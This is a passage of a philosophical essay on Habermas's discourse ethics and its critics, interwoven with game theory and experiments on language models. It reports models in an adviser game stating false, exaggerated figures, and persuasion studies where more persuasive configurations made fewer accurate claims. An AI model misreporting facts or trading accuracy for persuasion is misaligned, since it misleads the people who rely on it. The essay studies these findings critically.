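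Repetition explains a good deal of everyday honesty, but only as long as customers are likely to find out about a lie and to come back. It also makes Johnson's problem worse by multiplying the equilibria. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many, as Lorè and Heydari (2026) point out in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*.

A few economists have added a slight dislike of lying to their models. In a 2008 model by Stefano Demichelis and Jörgen Weibull, players care first about outcomes and prefer honesty only when the outcomes are equally good. Vesperoni observes that this preference is already a norm in Heath's sense, because it concerns what a person does, not what results from it. But the norm is very weak, since Viktor would never give up any money to follow it.

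### Agents that invent their own signals

AI researchers have tested whether purely self-interested agents can develop a language from nothing. They give learning programs meaningless symbols and a reward for good outcomes, then check whether the symbols come to carry information.

In 2018 Kris Cao and colleagues had pairs of agents divide up a set of items, with each agent knowing only its own valuations. The agents could make formal proposals and exchange symbols that had no fixed meaning. If they failed to agree within ten turns, neither got anything. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, reports that self-interested agents coordinated only through the proposals. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), another survey, reports that agents with prosocial rewards used the symbols and did better than selfish ones. A 2019 experiment on social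 dilemmas also failed to get self-interested agents to communicate.

Later work suggests that these failures, which seem to support Heath, were partly due to the choice of games. Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues found in 2021 that ordinary learning methods can produce informative signals between agents whose interests partly conflict. The agents communicated more when their interests overlapped more, much as in Crawford and Sobel's model. Cao's bargaining game had offered too little mutual benefit from talking. *The Signaler-Responder Game* (2024) gives a similar condition for a game small enough to analyse completely. Its agents settled on communication only when the signaller gained from signalling and the responder gained from responding.

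Communication may never emerge, even where both parties would benefit, because nobody gains by signalling unless others pay attention, or by paying attention unless others signal. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), a study of evolved robots, notes that the state in which nobody does either is evolutionarily stable. It also describes earlier experiments with colonies of robots that foraged among food and poison. Signals emerged quickly when the robots were related or when selection acted on whole colonies, but when the robots' interests conflicted, selection favoured those that suppressed information. Conflict with outsiders, however, can help communication within a group. In *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020), a team of agents developed its language faster when competing with a similar team.

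Agents can also coordinate perfectly without meaning the same thing by their signals. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), pairs of agents earned the maximum reward with the fewest signals needed, but in about 40 per cent of the experiments the two agents used those signals in exactly opposite ways. Mara might likewise raise red for thin ice and Jonas blue, each having learned to read the other's flags. Agents like these could not adapt when the researchers added a third agent. In Lewis's terms, the pair had two working conventions but no common language that a newcomer could learn.

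### Eight language models as biased advisers

A language model learns the usual meanings of words before it enters any game, so it does not have to invent signals. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight models in Viktor's position. They told each model the exact value of ω, its own bias and its payoff rule, and asked it for one short message to the receiver. Some prompts were neutral, some told the model to maximize its own payoff, and others told it that accurate and honest communication was important.

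The researchers registered their design in advance for four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Including follow-up tests, they made 39,569 calls to the models. They left Llama out of the pooled results because 16.4 per cent of its replies broke the required format.

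The receiver was a statistical procedure that the researchers fitted to each model's own messages, so it learned how that model's statements related to the truth. They then measured how much the messages revealed about ω, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (which of twenty equal bands contains ω).

| Bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
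|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed somewhat less information as their bias grew, but at every positive bias they revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. They mostly reported the true figure plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, for example, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The models revealed almost the same amount of information whether the prompt stressed payoff or honesty.

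This exaggeration gained the models nothing. When ω was 0.40 and the bias was 0.12, a typical message was "0.52". The receiver had learned to subtract 0.12, so it chose 0.40, and the model lost 0.0144, the same as if it had stated the truth and been believed.

In a further test, the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, but not where the boundaries were. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64 per cent. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did. The researchers took these percentages directly from the text of the messages because they had found that their original procedure misread messages about intervals. It had classed GPT-5.5 as using two intervals when the model had stated seven almost perfectly.

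A model can state a correct interval without calculating it, because Crawford and Sobel's formula is standard and was probably in its training data. To test this, the researchers gave the models an interval count too high to be possible. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the count and gave the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages, which suggests some calculation. The other models did so in at most 2 per cent. GPT-5.5 mostly sent bare labels such as "Interval 9".

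### Honesty, habit or a poor grasp of the game

People behave similarly. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang found in 2006 that senders in laboratory versions of this game reveal less as interests diverge, but still more than they would in equilibrium. Lorè and Heydari cite several studies with the same result, and others in which receivers trust messages too much despite knowing the sender's motives. Farrell and Rabin remark that people usually say whatever they would like the hearer to believe, even when the hearer has no reason to believe it. The models do the same. When the truth is 0.40, a sender with a bias of 0.12 says 0.52, the value that would benefit it most if the receiver believed it.

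Honesty therefore explains the models' behaviour poorly. The message "0.52" is false, and it is informative only to a receiver who has learned how the sender exaggerates. A tourist who received one such message and believed it would go past the safe ice. At the smallest bias, the models inflated almost all their figures in this way, even when reminded that honesty was important.

A poor grasp of the game explains some of the results. When the researchers asked the models outside the game which action each side would prefer, the reasoning models answered correctly 41 times out of 45. The other models did so 39 times out of 60, with Llama making most of their mistakes. The reasoning models generally understood what both sides wanted, but none of them adopted the equilibrium without a hint.

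The models also had no good reason to be vague. Vague messages make sense when an exact one would only lead the receiver to expect more exaggeration, but this receiver learned each model's pattern and corrected for it. At a bias of 0.12, a model's average loss would have been 0.0496 under equilibrium play, compared with 0.0144 if it were transparent. The hint raised the models' losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the models can play strategically but are not inclined to, and acknowledge that the test does not show what the models would do where vagueness would benefit them.

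Even the claim that they are not inclined to is open to doubt. Adding the bias is the best strategy against someone who believes every figure, and the prompts didn't tell the models how the receiver would interpret their messages. The models may have been acting strategically towards a receiver they took to be gullible, or they may have had a habit of answering such questions with the figure they had been told to want. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling the models how the receiver interprets their figures. If the models were told that the receiver subtracts 0.12 from every figure, and the truth was 0.40, a strategic model would report 0.64, a model with a fixed habit would still report 0.52, and an honest one would report 0.40.

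### Messages that steady small models

Cheap talk can also affect language models without giving them information. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play four games for ten rounds each, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game like that of the two hunters. In half of the 19,200 matches, each model sent a single non-binding sentence to the other before every move. The models changed their move from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. With messages, they also settled more often on the move that served both sides, and earned more. Lorè and Heydari had found in an earlier study that messages made cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma less erratic.

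Much of the switching without messages was not strategic. In the game Harmony, one move is best whatever the other player does, yet the model Qwen 2.5 changed its move in 99.8 per cent of rounds without messages. With messages, it did so in 9.3 per cent. Messages clearly steadied play in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and setting. They made it less steady in five, all of which described the game as a social or team situation.

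Lorè and colleagues then replayed recorded matches and changed only the latest message, to see whether its content mattered. It did matter for Qwen. A real message from the other player reduced expected switching by 12.9 percentage points, and unrelated filler text reduced it by 7.4, but filler presented as the other player's message increased it by 8.2. For another model, Falcon 3, plain filler worked about as well as a real message, so Falcon's steadier play is weak evidence that it understood or trusted what the other player had written.

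## The view that all discourse is shaped by power

Several of Habermas's critics argue that before anyone speaks, whether to cooperate or to deceive, social power has always already influenced who may talk, whom others will believe and what will pass for a good reason. Game theorists' models leave this influence out. In them, a signal means the same thing whoever sends it, and no message counts for less because of the sender's accent or job.

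Suppose Rosa, who cleans Viktor's fishing huts, tells a doctor that "the floor goes sideways" since she started her new blood-pressure pills. The doctor writes that she seems anxious and renews the prescription. Then a retired judge on the same pills reports "dizziness on standing", and the doctor lowers his dose. Both patients sincerely reported the same problem, and the doctor wasn't trying to deceive either of them.

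### Foucault on who may speak the truth

The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault gave the best-known version of the critics' argument in a lecture at the Collège de France in December 1970. In *Orders of discourse*, Foucault (1971) supposes that every society controls and selects what people say. Some of the controls are prohibitions, such as rules that reserve a subject for certain speakers. Others separate speakers whose words count from those who are disregarded.

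His main example is madness. He says that from the Middle Ages, Europeans treated a madman's words as void, so a madman could not give evidence or make a contract, though they sometimes thought he saw hidden truths. No doctor before the end of the eighteenth century thought to pay attention to what a madman said, or how and why he said it. Doctors now listen, but Foucault thinks the old division between reason and madness survives in the institutions that organize this listening and in the gap between doctor and patient. The note about Rosa's anxiety is a small example, because it treats her statement about the pills as a symptom.

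Foucault extends the argument to truth itself, but he grants, as his critics often overlook, that the difference between a true and a false proposition is neither arbitrary nor violent. He is criticising the "will to truth", a society's changing demand about what kind of statement can count as knowledge. In early Greece, he says, speech was true if someone entitled to pronounce it did so in the proper ritual. Truth came to depend on what the speech said only between Hesiod and Plato. Around 1600, especially in England, scholars began to favour things they could observe, measure and classify. Schools, publishers and laboratories sustain such preferences, and people then use the authority of accepted knowledge to support other kinds of speech, as when they justified nineteenth-century criminal law by appeal to medicine and psychiatry.

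The doctor could have taken Rosa's blood pressure while she was lying down and again after she stood up. A sharp fall would have supported her complaint, whatever her job. Power influenced whether anyone took the reading, but it would not have changed her blood pressure. Foucault's argument is therefore strongest as an account of which truths people look for and who gets to state them, but it does not show that power makes statements true.

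### Bourdieu on where words get their force

In *Language and Symbolic Power*, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1991) argues that Austin, and Habermas after him, looked inside language for a power that "comes to language from outside". In Homer, for example, a man about to address the assembly receives a staff, the skeptron, which shows that he speaks with the group's authority. Austin himself imagined someone who smashes a bottle against a new ship and says he names it the Mr Stalin. He uses the right words, but the naming fails because nobody chose him to do it. Bourdieu also cites French Catholics' complaints about modernized services, including one woman's horror at a chaplain who wanted to say mass over a dining table.

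These examples favour Bourdieu because naming a ship and celebrating mass both require an office, whereas Mara can warn Jonas about the ice without one. But Bourdieu also claims more broadly that what people say nearly always serves as a sign of wealth and authority as well as a message. He writes that speakers intend such signs "to be believed and obeyed". When the judge describes his dizziness, the doctor can also infer his education from his phrasing.

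Bourdieu observes that people with the least education and money mostly respond to formal settings with silence. In the French working-class families he describes, men could keep a dignified silence, but women had to explain symptoms to the doctor. Lower-middle-class neighbours then mocked the women for getting medical words wrong. Rosa faces the same difficulty, since she may sound ignorant if she uses her own words and ridiculous if she uses the doctor's.

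Hearers sometimes have good reason to consider a speaker's standing, as when Jonas trusts a hydrologist about ice. But a judge is no better than a cleaner at noticing that he is dizzy. If someone asked the doctor to defend treating the two patients' reports differently, she could hardly say that one patient was a judge. Bourdieu is right that the judge's standing influenced her, and Habermas can still explain why she would be embarrassed to admit it.

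### Young and Fraser on reasonable speech

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that people who are allowed to attend a meeting may still be excluded because nobody takes them seriously. She treated this as a second, internal form of exclusion. The Evergreen State College's *Norms of deliberation as culturally specific* quotes her objection that theorists who restrict democratic discussion to critical argument "assume a cultural bias". Under that bias, formal, orderly speech seems reasonable and other speech seems to lack substance. According to Scudder (2015), both Young and Lynn Sanders thought that this favours people who already have power, including white men, over groups that communicate through emotion or rhetoric.

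Young wanted deliberation to include greeting, rhetoric and storytelling. Stories matter most when a group has a grievance that the accepted vocabulary does not cover, and one of her examples is the feminist activism that led to laws against sexual harassment. She also distrusted appeals to the common good. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young describes some theorists as expecting citizens to set aside their particular loyalties. At a meeting about the clinic's opening hours, "what is good for patients" might already mean hours that suit office workers, so Rosa's request for evening appointments would sound like special pleading.

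Nancy Fraser, another political theorist, challenged Habermas's early history of the public sphere, which described the coffee houses and salons where private people began to debate public affairs in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Participants were supposed to ignore differences of rank, but nearly all of them were educated men with property. Fraser pointed to "subaltern counterpublics", where members of subordinate groups talk among themselves and work out their own view of their interests. If the cleaners talk after work and find that five of them get dizzy on the same pills, Rosa can return to the clinic with better evidence.

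Habermas accepted much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he later described many overlapping public spheres with porous boundaries, and admitted that he had neglected those of ordinary people. He could concede this without changing his theory much, because the cleaners are exchanging reasons too. Young's objection is harder to accommodate because it concerns what counts as a reason. But it also appeals to a standard that Habermas shares, that people should get a fair hearing. Deveaux, in *Effective Deliberative Inclusion of Women*, similarly finds that subordination in private life carries over into political deliberation, but accepts that deliberation can help minorities gain a better hearing.

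### Mouffe on consensus

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks that no reform could make a consensus fully inclusive. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), she argues that every consensus temporarily stabilizes some arrangement of power and "always entails some form of exclusion". Habermas's followers regard the obstacles to ideal discourse as practical, such as people's attachment to their own interests, while Mouffe thinks they are inherent in discourse.

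She relies on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy to argue that people can follow a procedure for settling disputes only if they already agree in many of their judgments, and that they agree because they share a particular way of life. That way of life also limits whose reasons they can appreciate. Without these limits, they would have no common ground and could not argue at all. Wittgenstein compared such perfect conditions to ice too smooth to walk on.

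Mouffe also cites Seyla Benhabib's rule that discussion is open to any excluded group that can "justifiably show" that a proposed norm affects it. The rule is less open than it looks because the people already in the discussion have to decide whether the group has shown this.

Mouffe proposes "agonistic pluralism" in place of consensus. Opponents accept liberty and equality but disagree about what these require, and they treat each other as adversaries who have a right to defend their views. She thinks changing sides is more like a conversion than being persuaded by argument.

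Mouffe's case is weaker where it moves from excluding options to excluding people. The clinic's decision to close at six rules out closing at eight, but Rosa may have had a full say in it. Wittgenstein's argument shows that people need some shared way of life before they can argue, but not that they can't widen it to include others. Knops (2012) calls it contradictory to assert that universal rational consensus is impossible in principle. He would keep Mouffe's emphasis on conflict, but as one stage in a longer discussion that moves towards less partial agreements.

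### Does the critic need a standard?

Habermas's best-known reply to Foucault is that Foucault contradicts himself. Foucault's histories read as criticism of domination, but criticism requires norms, and Foucault gives no justification for his. *Foucault's Ethics of Power* explains that Charles Taylor made a similar charge, but thought Foucault's work implied a commitment to freedom and truth, and that these were worth rescuing from Foucault's own rejection of them.

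The charge works against anyone who says that discourse is nothing but power, since that statement would itself be only an exercise of power. It works less well against the critics' more careful claims. Foucault's concession about true propositions lets him offer his histories as true. Mouffe openly endorses liberty and equality, and accepts limits on which positions a democracy should treat as legitimate. She denies only that those limits follow from reason or morality, and wants people to acknowledge them as political choices.

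Habermas is also in a weak position to demand a foundation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Herbert Schnädelbach's objection that Habermas explains how communication holds modern societies together, but that this explanation does not justify any criticism of them. Rosa can know that the doctor treated her unfairly without a theory of either kind.

### Systematically distorted communication

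Habermas's other reply is that his theory already has a name for what the critics describe, "systematically distorted communication." Gross (2010), in *Systematically Distorted Communication*, reconstructs the idea from Habermas's writings. Unlike a manipulator, who deceives other people about what he is doing, at least one participant in such communication deceives himself, because he believes he is trying to reach an understanding when he is acting strategically.

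In one of Gross's cases, drug-company promotions bias what American doctors prescribe. Rosa's doctor might have learned about the pills from a sales representative and might sincerely believe that they rarely cause dizziness. If Rosa questioned the doctor's sincerity, the doctor could honestly defend it, and the company would still benefit. Habermas wrote of "structural violence", which goes unnoticed and blocks the conversations in which people could examine such beliefs. He called the resulting shared illusions ideologies.

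Gross also retells a story from Victor Klemperer, a rabbi's son who survived the Nazi years in Dresden. While fleeing the city near the end of the war, Klemperer befriended a pharmacist who opposed the war and resented Hitler's contempt for other nations. After an air raid she suddenly told him, "it is a Jewish war after all". Klemperer thought that Nazism had entered people through single words and idioms that they repeated without thinking. He wrote that someone who hears "fanatical" instead of "heroic" long enough will come to believe that heroes have to be fanatics.

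The concept describes these cases well, but it conflicts with Habermas's earlier assumption that speakers can usually tell whether they want to influence someone or to reach an understanding, because the doctor cannot tell. Gross notes that Habermas virtually ignored the concept in his later work, even though communicative action cannot operate while the distortion lasts.

Mouffe's position implies a further objection, that nobody can call speech distorted without some idea of undistorted speech, and she thinks undistorted speech is impossible. It is also unclear who could diagnose the distortion. Habermas took psychoanalysis as his model, but his translator Thomas McCarthy pointed out that society has no precise equivalent of the suffering patient who works through resistance with an analyst. Anyone who tells the doctor that she has deceived herself claims the kind of authority Foucault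 studied.

Habermas can answer the first objection by comparing cases. A clinic that measures the blood pressure of every dizzy patient distorts less than one that measures only the judge's, and we can see this without having seen a perfect clinic. Young's proposals and the cleaners' meetings are improvements in the same sense. With this defence, Habermas can no longer claim that ordinary speech is free of power, but he can still claim that reasons sometimes correct the effects of power.

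### What a model could learn from unequal text

Doctors write the clinic's notes, the textbooks and the journal articles, while Rosa's complaint is recorded only as "seems anxious". People who kept silent left no text at all. If notes about cleaners mention anxiety more often than notes about judges, a language model trained on them predicts text better if it learns that association, whether or not cleaners are more anxious. The model could then repeat the doctor's prejudice without having any goal that the prejudice serves.

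Research on the values that models take from their training has had mixed results. In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) cites Yang and Roberts (2023) on how models absorb the censorship and propaganda of authoritarian states. But he also cites Khan and colleagues (2025) as evidence that the match between a model's training languages and its cultural values is erratic and depends on context. Other researchers found that a model's values vary with the language of the conversation, and that the content of the text used for later training was not the main cause of shifts in those values. Kovač and colleagues (2023) suggested that a model is better understood as a superposition of many perspectives, with the context bringing out one or another.

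So a model does not simply adopt one ranking of people from its training text. That would not reassure Bourdieu, because the way a person writes is part of the context. A model that gives Rosa a soothing answer and the judge a medical one would have learned both perspectives, and also learned to match them to the speaker's rank.

If the critics are right, no human discourse is purely communicative, including the text a model is trained on. A model might still learn to argue fairly from it. Children learn to give reasons from people who also interrupt, flatter and pull rank, and some later use reasons against those same people. Training text also includes challenges to power, such as patients' complaints, union leaflets and the works of Foucault. But the critics' view gives reason to doubt that learning from human argument will by itself teach a model to give everyone an equal hearing.

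### Monti on who chooses the words

Monti is more concerned with how models affect the people who talk to them. He denies that chatbots are communicative agents, but he thinks they can change the words people use to judge their own lives. He draws on Taylor's idea of "strong evaluation", in which people step back from a desire and ask whether it is admirable or contemptible. This requires a shared vocabulary, which people normally revise by talking with one another.

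In what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls "value capture", an institution presents an explicit and usually simplified version of a person's rich or still-forming values, and that version takes over the person's reasoning. For example, a student starts out curious and ends up caring only about grades. Monti argues that chatbots can capture values without simplifying them, because they adapt their language to each user.

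Suppose the clinic introduces a chatbot whose developer has told it to speak of "adherence" and "managing worries". Rosa asks it whether she should stop taking the pills. After some weeks, she thinks of herself as a patient with poor adherence, when she might have seen herself as someone who had noticed a problem. She had no say in these words and doesn't know that someone chose them. Monti thinks the chatbot cannot question its instructions either.

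Monti calls this a risk of domination, which Philip Pettit defines as a capacity to interfere arbitrarily in another person's choices. A developer can have this capacity without meaning any harm or even using it, so Monti doesn't have to show that developers are already steering people. But the definition may also cover newspapers and school boards, which choose words for large audiences too. Chatbots differ mainly in talking to each person privately, so users may not notice that thousands of others are hearing the same vocabulary.

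Monti says that chatbots add an arbitrary element to the conversation by using evaluative language erratically, but this point works against the rest of his argument. Pettit calls power arbitrary when it need not track the interests of the people it affects, and random variation isn't a power that anyone holds. An erratic chatbot would also be bad at capturing values, since capture requires one way of speaking to take over. Monti's argument is stronger where developers deliberately fix the vocabulary through filters and instructions. He doesn't measure how much this changes the way users see themselves. Researchers could test this by giving similar patients chatbots with different vocabularies and comparing how the patients describe their own decisions some months later.

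## Whether understanding a statement requires judging its reasons

Habermas replied to the critics of power that reasons can sometimes correct power's effects. He based this view partly on a theory of meaning in which nobody can understand what others say without some grasp of their reasons. If he is right, a language model that understands human writing has also learned to handle reasons, and perhaps to judge them.

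### From truth to acceptability

Many philosophers explain the meaning of a sentence by what would make it true. On this view, understanding "The ice is thin" means knowing what the ice would have to be like for the sentence to be true. The British philosopher Michael Dummett objected that nobody can find out whether certain sentences are true. "An otter crossed this lake a thousand years ago today" is easy to understand, yet nobody can go back and look. But people know what would justify someone in saying it, such as an entry in a monk's diary. Dummett therefore proposed that understanding a sentence means knowing when a speaker would be justified in asserting it.

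Habermas extended this idea from assertions to everything people do with words. He took from the psychologist Karl Bühler the view that language represents the world, appeals to a hearer and expresses the speaker. A theory of assertion covers only the first of these, so he replaced justified assertion with the broader notion of acceptability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his formula that we understand a speech act "when we know what makes it acceptable", which means knowing what kinds of reasons the speaker could give. If Mara tells Jonas that the ice is thin, she could cite a gauge reading. If she tells him he ought to stay off it, she needs a reason such as the risk to the rescue team. If she says she is frightened, she can't prove it, but he can see whether she acts frightened.

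In *The Theory of Communicative Action* Habermas made the stronger claim that an interpreter cannot describe a speaker's reasons as neutrally as a botanist describes leaves. To see something as a reason is to see that it is meant to support a claim, and he thought nobody could see that without considering whether it does. The interpreter may still agree, disagree or put off deciding. If he is right, anyone who understands an argument is already taking part in it, if only silently.

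### Knowing, judging and being moved

This claim is hard to assess without distinguishing between knowing what would count as a reason for a statement, judging whether that reason is good, and believing or doing something because of it.

A historian might read a text by a thirteenth-century Cathar, a member of a Christian movement that the Church condemned as heretical. The Cathar argues that the devil made the visible world, citing the verse in Matthew's Gospel that a good tree cannot bear bad fruit. The historian knows that a Gospel verse counts as a reason for this writer and that a fossil would not. She doesn't believe in the devil, and the argument doesn't change her beliefs about the world.

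Habermas is right that she still has to do some judging. To follow the argument, she must see that the verse supports the conclusion if God is the tree and the world is the fruit. If the next step looks like nonsense, she has to decide whether the writer reasoned badly or she misread the Latin, and she can do so only by asking what follows from what. But she is judging only whether the argument is good given the writer's premises. She can understand him equally well if she thinks those premises are absurd or has no opinion about them.

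A telephone fraudster takes even less part in the argument. He rings the retired judge, says he works for the bank, and urges him to move his savings to a "safe account" because thieves have his password. He knows which reasons the judge will accept, and he knows they are bad reasons. He mentions a recent purchase, which he found on a stolen statement, and points out that the judge's phone shows the bank's number, which he has faked.

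If the fraudster reads from a script, he may know only that certain lines get results. But if the judge says that the bank has never rung him so late before, and the script doesn't cover this, the fraudster must work out what would satisfy someone with the judge's beliefs. This requires him to judge how well one statement supports another. He may be better at this than most honest people, but the skill doesn't motivate him not to steal the judge's money.

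Understanding an unfamiliar argument seems to require some skill in judging reasons, but people can exercise that skill from someone else's point of view and without being moved by any of the reasons. The fraudster doesn't take such reasons seriously himself, but he depends on people who do, as the parasitism thesis suggests.

### Heath's objection

Joseph Heath, who defends Habermas's conclusion about strategic speech with a different argument, thinks this theory of meaning may work only for truth. Anyone who knows English can understand "The perch under the blue hut are left-handed" the first time they hear it. Dummett's approach might explain this, because we can use what a sentence's parts contribute to work out when asserting it would be justified. But we can't work out illocutionary force this way, since no part of "The ice is thin" makes it a warning instead of a report.

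Claims to rightness raise a further difficulty. Suppose a visitor to a village hears that nobody may speak in the sauna before noon. She understands the rule well enough to follow or break it, but has no idea how anyone would justify it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this threatens more than the theory of meaning, because Habermas wanted the reasons that give an utterance its meaning also to bind the people who accept it, so that agreement in speech would carry over into action. If the visitor can understand the rule without those reasons, the rule's meaning is not what binds people who accept it.

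Habermas later called truth the model case of a validity claim and rightness only analogous to it, but he did not explain the analogy. Heath (1998), in *What is a Validity Claim?*, argues that an explanation would have to meet two conditions. Rightness and sincerity must each be the property that good inferences preserve in some suitable logic, as truth is in ordinary logic. Each must also be the central concept in a theory of meaning for some class of speech acts.

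Commands partly meet the logical condition. "Keep every child off the ice" and "Lena is a child" together yield "Keep Lena off the ice", although a command is neither true nor false. Sincerity meets the condition less well, because it does not pass from premises to conclusion as truth does. Mara may sincerely say that the ice is thin near every inlet and that her hut is near an inlet, but if she has never put the two together, she does not yet believe the conclusion.

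The best reply on Habermas's behalf is that force doesn't need to be built up from parts. A language has endlessly many sentences but far fewer uses for them, so people can learn what warnings, promises and rules are one at a time. Much of what they learn is what kind of reason is relevant to each. The visitor doesn't know why nobody may speak before noon, but she knows that an old custom or a sleeping neighbour might explain the rule and a thermometer reading would not. Without knowing that, she could hardly tell a rule from a threat or a prediction.

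I find no comparable rescue for the stronger claim.

According to the reply, a hearer needs to know what would count as a reason for a statement in order to understand it, but she need not know the actual reason, judge it or accept it.

### Meaning as a place in a network of inferences

The American philosopher Robert Brandom has worked out in more detail how reasons could make up meaning. His theory, inferentialism, holds that a statement's meaning is its place in a network of inferences: what supports it, what follows from it and what it rules out. These include everyday inferences, such as the step from "I have twenty dollars" to "I can buy a twenty-dollar paperback", as well as logical ones.

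Brandom describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping, in which people track what each speaker is committed to and entitled to say. When Mara says that the ice is three centimetres thick, Jonas takes her to be committed to the claim that it is unsafe to walk on. He also thinks that she can't consistently add that a car could cross, and that she is entitled to her claim if she has measured the ice. The historian keeps score in the same way. She records the Cathar's commitments without taking them on, though this requires some grasp of what follows from what.

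Inferentialism also weakens Heath's contrast between content and force. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1991 that inferentialism cannot explain how the meanings of words combine. If people commonly infer that brown cows are dangerous, that inference would be part of the meaning of "brown cow", even though neither "brown" nor "cow" implies danger. Brandom answers that languages are less neatly built from parts than philosophers suppose. If he is right, it is less of a problem for Habermas that force isn't built from parts either.

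Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that inferentialism suits language models in some respects. A model learns from patterns in text that an apple is a fruit, without anyone programming in a rule of logic. In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) reports Reto Gubelmann's related view that the norms of speech leave traces in training text that a model can learn.

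Arai and Tsugawa go further and suggest that human ratings in post-training set a standard of correctness for models, with bad ratings acting as sanctions. This is less convincing. A rater who prefers one answer to another need not give a reason, and Arai and Tsugawa themselves expect a model to start giving unethical answers if raters consistently marked down ethical ones. Habermas would not call the result an agreement, just as he would not if Mara paid Jonas to nod. Arai and Tsugawa also leave open whether models use concepts in Brandom's full sense. A model could learn the network of inferences well enough to keep score and still be in the fraudster's position.

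### Replies that mirror the reader

Experiments on persuasion show how models use reasons when asked to change someone's mind. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, studied this using Habermas's theory. They used posts from ChangeMyView, an internet forum where people state an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and give an award to anyone who changes their view. All the posts dated from before 2016, so no language model had written the human replies.

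The researchers gave social and political posts to three older models, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B-instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, and told each that it had one chance to change the writer's view. Automatic classifiers scored the replies for nine qualities, including knowledge, trust, support, similarity and conflict. Nearly every model reply expressed trust, often with a phrase like "I understand your perspective", but few award-winning human replies did. The award-winning replies stood out for conveying knowledge and similarity, which the models conveyed less often.

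Successful human replies also tended to mirror the post in some respects, for example by answering an appeal to knowledge with more knowledge. The models' replies mostly mirrored posts in similar ways. GPT-3.5-turbo mirrored support, knowledge and similarity even more than the successful humans did, while the other two models tended to mirror somewhat less. In a further test with 100 posts, in 83 per cent of cases most raters judged GPT-3.5-turbo's reply more likely than the award-winning human one to change the writer's view. However, the original writers never saw the models' replies, so the raters could only guess what would persuade them.

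Dönmez and Falenska use the term "illocutionary intents" loosely for the nine qualities, since winning someone's trust is a perlocutionary effect. The classifiers also did not test whether a model would stand by what it had written. A phrase that appears in nearly every reply, whatever the post, is weak evidence that the model has understood anyone's perspective. The study shows that models, like the fraudster, can reproduce the manner of a considerate arguer.

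### More claims, less accuracy

Larger experiments measured changes of opinion directly. In those reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models, and then rated the statements again. The researchers told the models to persuade people using one of eight approaches, and compared the results with a control group's.

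Offering facts and evidence was the most effective approach and moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the person's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Across the eight approaches, each extra checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion.

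Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful conversations (same models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
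| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling Llama-3.1-405B to make up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The method in the top row is close to a pure case of handling reasons from outside. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The first model wrote at least twelve possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect, without assessing whether its reasons were good. Yet telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive, which suggests that the loss of accuracy was a by-product of the search for persuasive material and that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people.

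Models have since beaten very skilled people at this task. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but the AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further. When the researchers held a model to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had since been coached, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Speed, length and the number of claims all changed together, so this result can't show that the claims alone made the difference. But the number of claims predicted persuasion closely for both people and models, and more closely than the number of accurate claims did.

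Hearers were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how much hearers thought the persuader had lied or made things up. This fits poorly with Mercier and Sperber's view that people are demanding when they assess others' arguments, although few people could check 37 claims in a conversation lasting about a quarter of an hour. It also shows that people can be persuaded by reasons without judging them well. The persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after they had talked with an AI system.

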